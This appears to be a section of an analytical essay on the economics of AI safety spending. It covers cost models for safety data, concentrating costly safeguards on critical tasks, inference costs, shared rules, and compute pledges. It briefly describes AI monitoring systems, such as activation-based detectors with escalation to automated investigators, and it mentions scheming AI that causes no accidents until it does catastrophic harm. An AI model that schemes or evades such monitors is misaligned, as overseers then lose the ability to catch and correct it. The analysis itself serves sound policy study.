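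Leaving the provider's own data aside, a company that buys *k* data points has a total cost of

Ab/k^β + λk.

The first part is the loss from accidents. A measures how strongly the company's profit depends on its cost per sale, and b how much accidents add to that cost. β sets how quickly more data makes accidents rarer, and λ is the price of a data point. One more data point costs λ and reduces the loss from accidents by βAb/k^(β+1). The company stops buying when these are equal, which gives

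k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

A grows as a power of the market's size, with an exponent less than 1, so spending on safety data grows more slowly than the market. If β is 0.5, the exponent is 2/3, and a market ten times as large leads to 10^(2/3), or about 4.6, times as much data. The table assumes a price of $10 per data point and starts with Ab at $20 million.

| Market size | Data points | Spending on data | Loss from accidents |
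|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 10 | 46,000 | $464,000 | $928,000 |
| 100 | 215,000 | $2.2 million | $4.3 million |

When the market grows tenfold, accidents per sale fall by more than half, but the total loss from accidents still rises 4.6 times. Spending grows more nearly in proportion to the market when data is less effective. For example, with β at 0.1, a tenfold increase in the market leads to 8.1 times as much data.

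Competition makes companies buy more safety data. In the subscription example, suppose A prevents a small amount of accident costs. For every dollar it saves per subscription, its profit rises by about $1.07, because it also takes business from B, which loses 27 cents. If both companies make the same saving, each gains only 80 cents per dollar. Each company therefore has more reason to buy safety data than if the two acted together. Tsoy shows that this holds generally in the model. This doesn't mean companies buy too much for society, because industry profit leaves out the harm accidents do to customers.

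The provider can also pay for safety data, which improves the model for every company at once. Its data fits each company's product less well, so *n* of its data points are worth only n^ρ of a company's own, where ρ is between 0 and 1. Each company responds by buying n^ρ fewer data points itself. As long as the companies still buy some, the finished products are no safer than before, and the provider has only saved the companies money. It gets part of that saving back through higher access fees. The saving depends on the price of data and the number of companies, but not on how many people use their products. The provider's spending therefore stops rising with market size once the market is large enough for companies to buy their own data.

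For example, suppose a provider serves ten companies for a flat fee, ρ is 0.5, and the provider's fees equal half of what the companies save. A data point costs the provider 10 cents and a company $10. The provider stops at 62,500 points, which are worth 250 of a company's own points, so each company buys 9,750 instead of 10,000. In a market a hundred times as large, each company wants about 215,000 points, but the provider still supplies 62,500. The combined profit of the provider and the companies would be highest if the provider supplied 250,000. The companies would gain by paying for this together, but they don't because each bargains with the provider separately.

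Tsoy's model describes frequent, minor errors, which a company can learn about from complaints and reduce steadily with more data. It excludes catastrophic risk. A scheming AI might cause no accidents until it did enormous harm. A company also can't lose more than it owns, so potential losses give it too little reason to prevent a disaster that would do far more damage to everyone else. Tsoy's model therefore doesn't show that companies will pay for measures against scheming.

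### Expensive safeguards for critical tasks

When a safety measure adds a cost at each use, a developer can reduce the total by using it only for the most dangerous tasks, as Ozzie Gooen proposes in *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* (June 2026). A safeguard that makes an action 100 times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost if developers apply it to 0.1% of actions. The safeguard could be a series of extra checks or a separate agent that developers have vetted much more heavily.

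Finding the right 0.1% is difficult, though Gooen thinks some cases are obvious, since moving a large company's main database is clearly more critical than moving a local one. If developers sold very reliable agents at 100 times the normal price, he expects customers would choose them for some of their most important work. Companies can also arrange their work so that only a few agents can do anything dangerous, just as they give only a few employees access to the bank account.

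Customers would mostly pay to protect themselves, though. A company has a strong reason to pay 100 times as much for a task that could damage its own database, but less reason if the task could harm strangers instead. With automatic selection, even a low rate of false alarms is expensive because most tasks are harmless. If a program catches every critical task but also flags 1% of the ordinary ones, it sends about 1.1% of all tasks to the expensive safeguard, and the total cost rises by 109% instead of 10%.

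Some critical work also uses far more than 0.1% of a company's compute. Gooen's examples include developing new frontier models (the most capable ones). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research and development used about 12% of its AI research compute in one week of July. If all of that work used 100 times as much compute, the company would need almost 13 times as much research compute in total. Anthropic would have to limit the safeguard to a small part of the work, such as approving changes to the training code.

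Gooen accepts that risk could be spread across too many tasks for his proposal to work, though he doesn't expect it. OpenAI's monitoring system is a partial test of the idea. Cheap detectors read the model's internal activity at every token, and more expensive automated investigators examine only suspicious cases. The system still adds about 20% to costs, compared with about 1% for Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are also staged. The two systems do different jobs, since OpenAI's investigators may have to go through a long sequence of an agent's actions. But OpenAI's figure shows that reserving expensive checks for a few cases doesn't always keep the total cost low.

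### Whether costs at each use will persist

Costs that recur with each use matter more if running models stays expensive. Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that it will. He estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training compute of the first reasoning models, and that most of their improvement came from using about 30 times as much compute per answer. He also estimates that matching the effect of 100 times more compute per answer takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. He therefore expects further progress in reasoning to depend mostly on longer, more expensive answers. A company has to pay for each of those answers separately, whereas it can spread a training cost over more customers.

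Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these costs start high but fall quickly. It estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year.

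Epoch AI cautions that the measured fall may be partly an illusion, because small models that learn from the outputs of larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem to be more brittle elsewhere. It adds that models below a certain size may be unable to work well as general agents. It also thinks Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on too little data, because better training methods can greatly increase what reinforcement learning achieves with the same compute.

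Even if Epoch AI is right, falling prices reduce a safeguard's cost in dollars but not as a percentage of the total. Suppose an answer costs $1 and monitoring adds 20 cents. If both become ten times cheaper, the answer costs 10 cents and the monitoring 2 cents. The developer saves 90%, but a competitor without monitoring still pays a sixth less per answer.

The percentage falls only if the price of monitoring falls faster than the price of the model being monitored. That could happen when the monitor has to detect something familiar, such as a known type of fraud, because its ability can stay constant and the developer benefits from the whole fall in prices that Epoch AI describes. If the monitor has to interpret the newest model's plans, the developer would have to keep replacing it with a more capable one, and may never get the lower price.

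### Shared tools and common rules

Sharing works best for fixed costs. If ten developers each need the same $100 million dataset, they can build it once and pay $10 million each, or split the cost in proportion to sales so that the smallest pay much less. Copying the dataset costs almost nothing, so whoever builds it could give it away, letting new companies enter the market without paying for it. But someone still has to pay for the original, and Tsoy's provider builds too little because it recovers only half of what its data saves other companies.

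Free data doesn't necessarily make products safer, either. If a regulator required the provider in the earlier example to supply 250,000 data points instead of 62,500, each company would cut its own purchases from 9,750 to 9,500, and its product would be as safe as before. The regulator could raise safety by setting a minimum for the finished product above the level companies would choose, or by subsidising the data they buy. Halving the price would increase the amount by 59%. Tsoy warns that strict minimums reduce profits, so companies might stop using the model or the provider might leave the market.

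Sharing reduces per-use costs and proportional training costs less. An open safety classifier saves every developer the work of building one, but each developer still has to run it on every conversation. A rule that binds every developer helps more with these costs. A loses $92 million when it alone pays $10 per subscription, but $72 million when both companies have to pay, and B no longer profits from A's caution. Subscribers bear part of the cost, since both companies now charge $76 instead of $70.

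A common rule also creates a reason to cheat. If B secretly stops paying while A continues, B's profit rises from $128 million to $228 million, so someone has to check that both comply. Competitors the rule doesn't cover can still avoid the cost. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American AI companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China if they slow down alone. Nevertheless, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026).

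A rule that requires a measure with a large fixed cost can protect big companies from smaller competitors. A regulator could avoid this by providing the dataset or the tests, so that each developer pays only for the compute.

Governments could also make compute cheaper, but this may not improve safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a study co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu in which competitors divide their spending between safety and performance. If the competitors are alike, cheaper compute makes them safer only when an equal increase in both kinds of spending raises safety more than performance. If safety gets much harder as models improve, cheaper compute makes them less safe. Subsidising a company that has fallen behind can also reduce safety, because competitors take more risks when they are closer together. The summary concludes that conditional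 subsidies, such as a discount for passing a safety audit, would probably work much better.

### Pledges to spend a fixed share

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen sources who said the team never got close to this amount. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and the company disbanded the team in less than a year. Tech Brew, citing a *New Yorker* investigation, reports that the team got 1–2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

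The promise was also vague. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little for three years and most of it in the fourth. The promise was also for a fixed amount, because the 20% referred to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had given the team 20% of that compute in each of the four years while its total compute tripled each year, the team's share of the total would have fallen from 20% in the first year to 0.7% in the fourth.

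Other proposals set the share higher. In 2024, Bengio and colleagues called for companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use (cited in Gan, 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*). *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that companies commit 25% of their compute to safety once models score 205 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, and more after that. GPT-6 Astra scores 169, so the commitment wouldn't apply yet. The 25% is based on nuclear power stations, where safety often accounts for 20–30% of construction costs. But those costs come from the particular safety systems a power station needs, so they are weak evidence of how much an AI company should spend.

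Current spending is far below these targets. EconoTimes reports that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research compute in the same week of July 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company would expect its figures to change if developers agreed to slow down together. That fits the subscription example, in which paying is easier when competitors pay too.

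Outsiders would have trouble checking a pledge. Commenters on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* point out that they can't work out the share of research that goes to safety from published papers, because companies keep most of their work on improving language models secret. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record what every chip is used for and publish totals that auditors can check. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That would be accurate enough to confirm the change in their example, where capabilities research falls from 66% of compute to 20%, but it might not be enough to tell whether a company spends 3% or 6% on safety. Auditors would also have to decide which research counts as safety, and some safety research also improves capabilities.

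Requiring developers to spend a set share of their budgets on alignment works poorly for measures with large fixed costs. Suppose every developer had to spend 10%, and each needed the earlier measure, with its fixed cost of $20 million and proportional rate of 3%. A developer with a $100 million budget would spend $10 million, less than half of the $23 million the measure costs. One with a $10 billion budget would have to spend $1 billion, about three times the measure's $320 million cost, and might spend the excess on work only loosely related to safety.

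A required share can also discourage efficiency. If Anthropic had pledged to devote 20% of its serving compute to safety, cutting its classifiers' share from 23.7% to about 1% would have broken the pledge unless the company found other safety uses for the compute.

Setting aside a share of resources is easier to defend for research into problems that nobody knows how to solve, such as scheming in very capable models, because a regulator has no finished measure to look up the cost of. Gan models a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and serving customers while AI rapidly improves. In this model, a company that commits to a constant safety share before it knows how well safety research works does almost as well as one that knows in advance, unless the safety research also speeds up capabilities.

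But Gan assumes that progress in safety depends on the share of compute devoted to it, not the amount. If a fixed amount of research is enough regardless of the company's size, a constant share will eventually provide more than the company needs. Gan also finds that when the compute for safety research is taken from customers, research should get more compute relative to customers early on, because early knowledge reduces every later risk. In a scenario that assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, allocating compute this way lowers the chance to 51%. Both figures depend on the assumed risk and are not forecasts.

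For known problems, regulators could therefore set a safety standard for the finished model and let each developer meet it as cheaply as it can. They could also require developers to devote a minimum share of each year's research compute to unsolved problems. Specifying which year's budget the share comes from would avoid the ambiguity at OpenAI in 2023, when its own safety team couldn't tell how much compute it was supposed to get.
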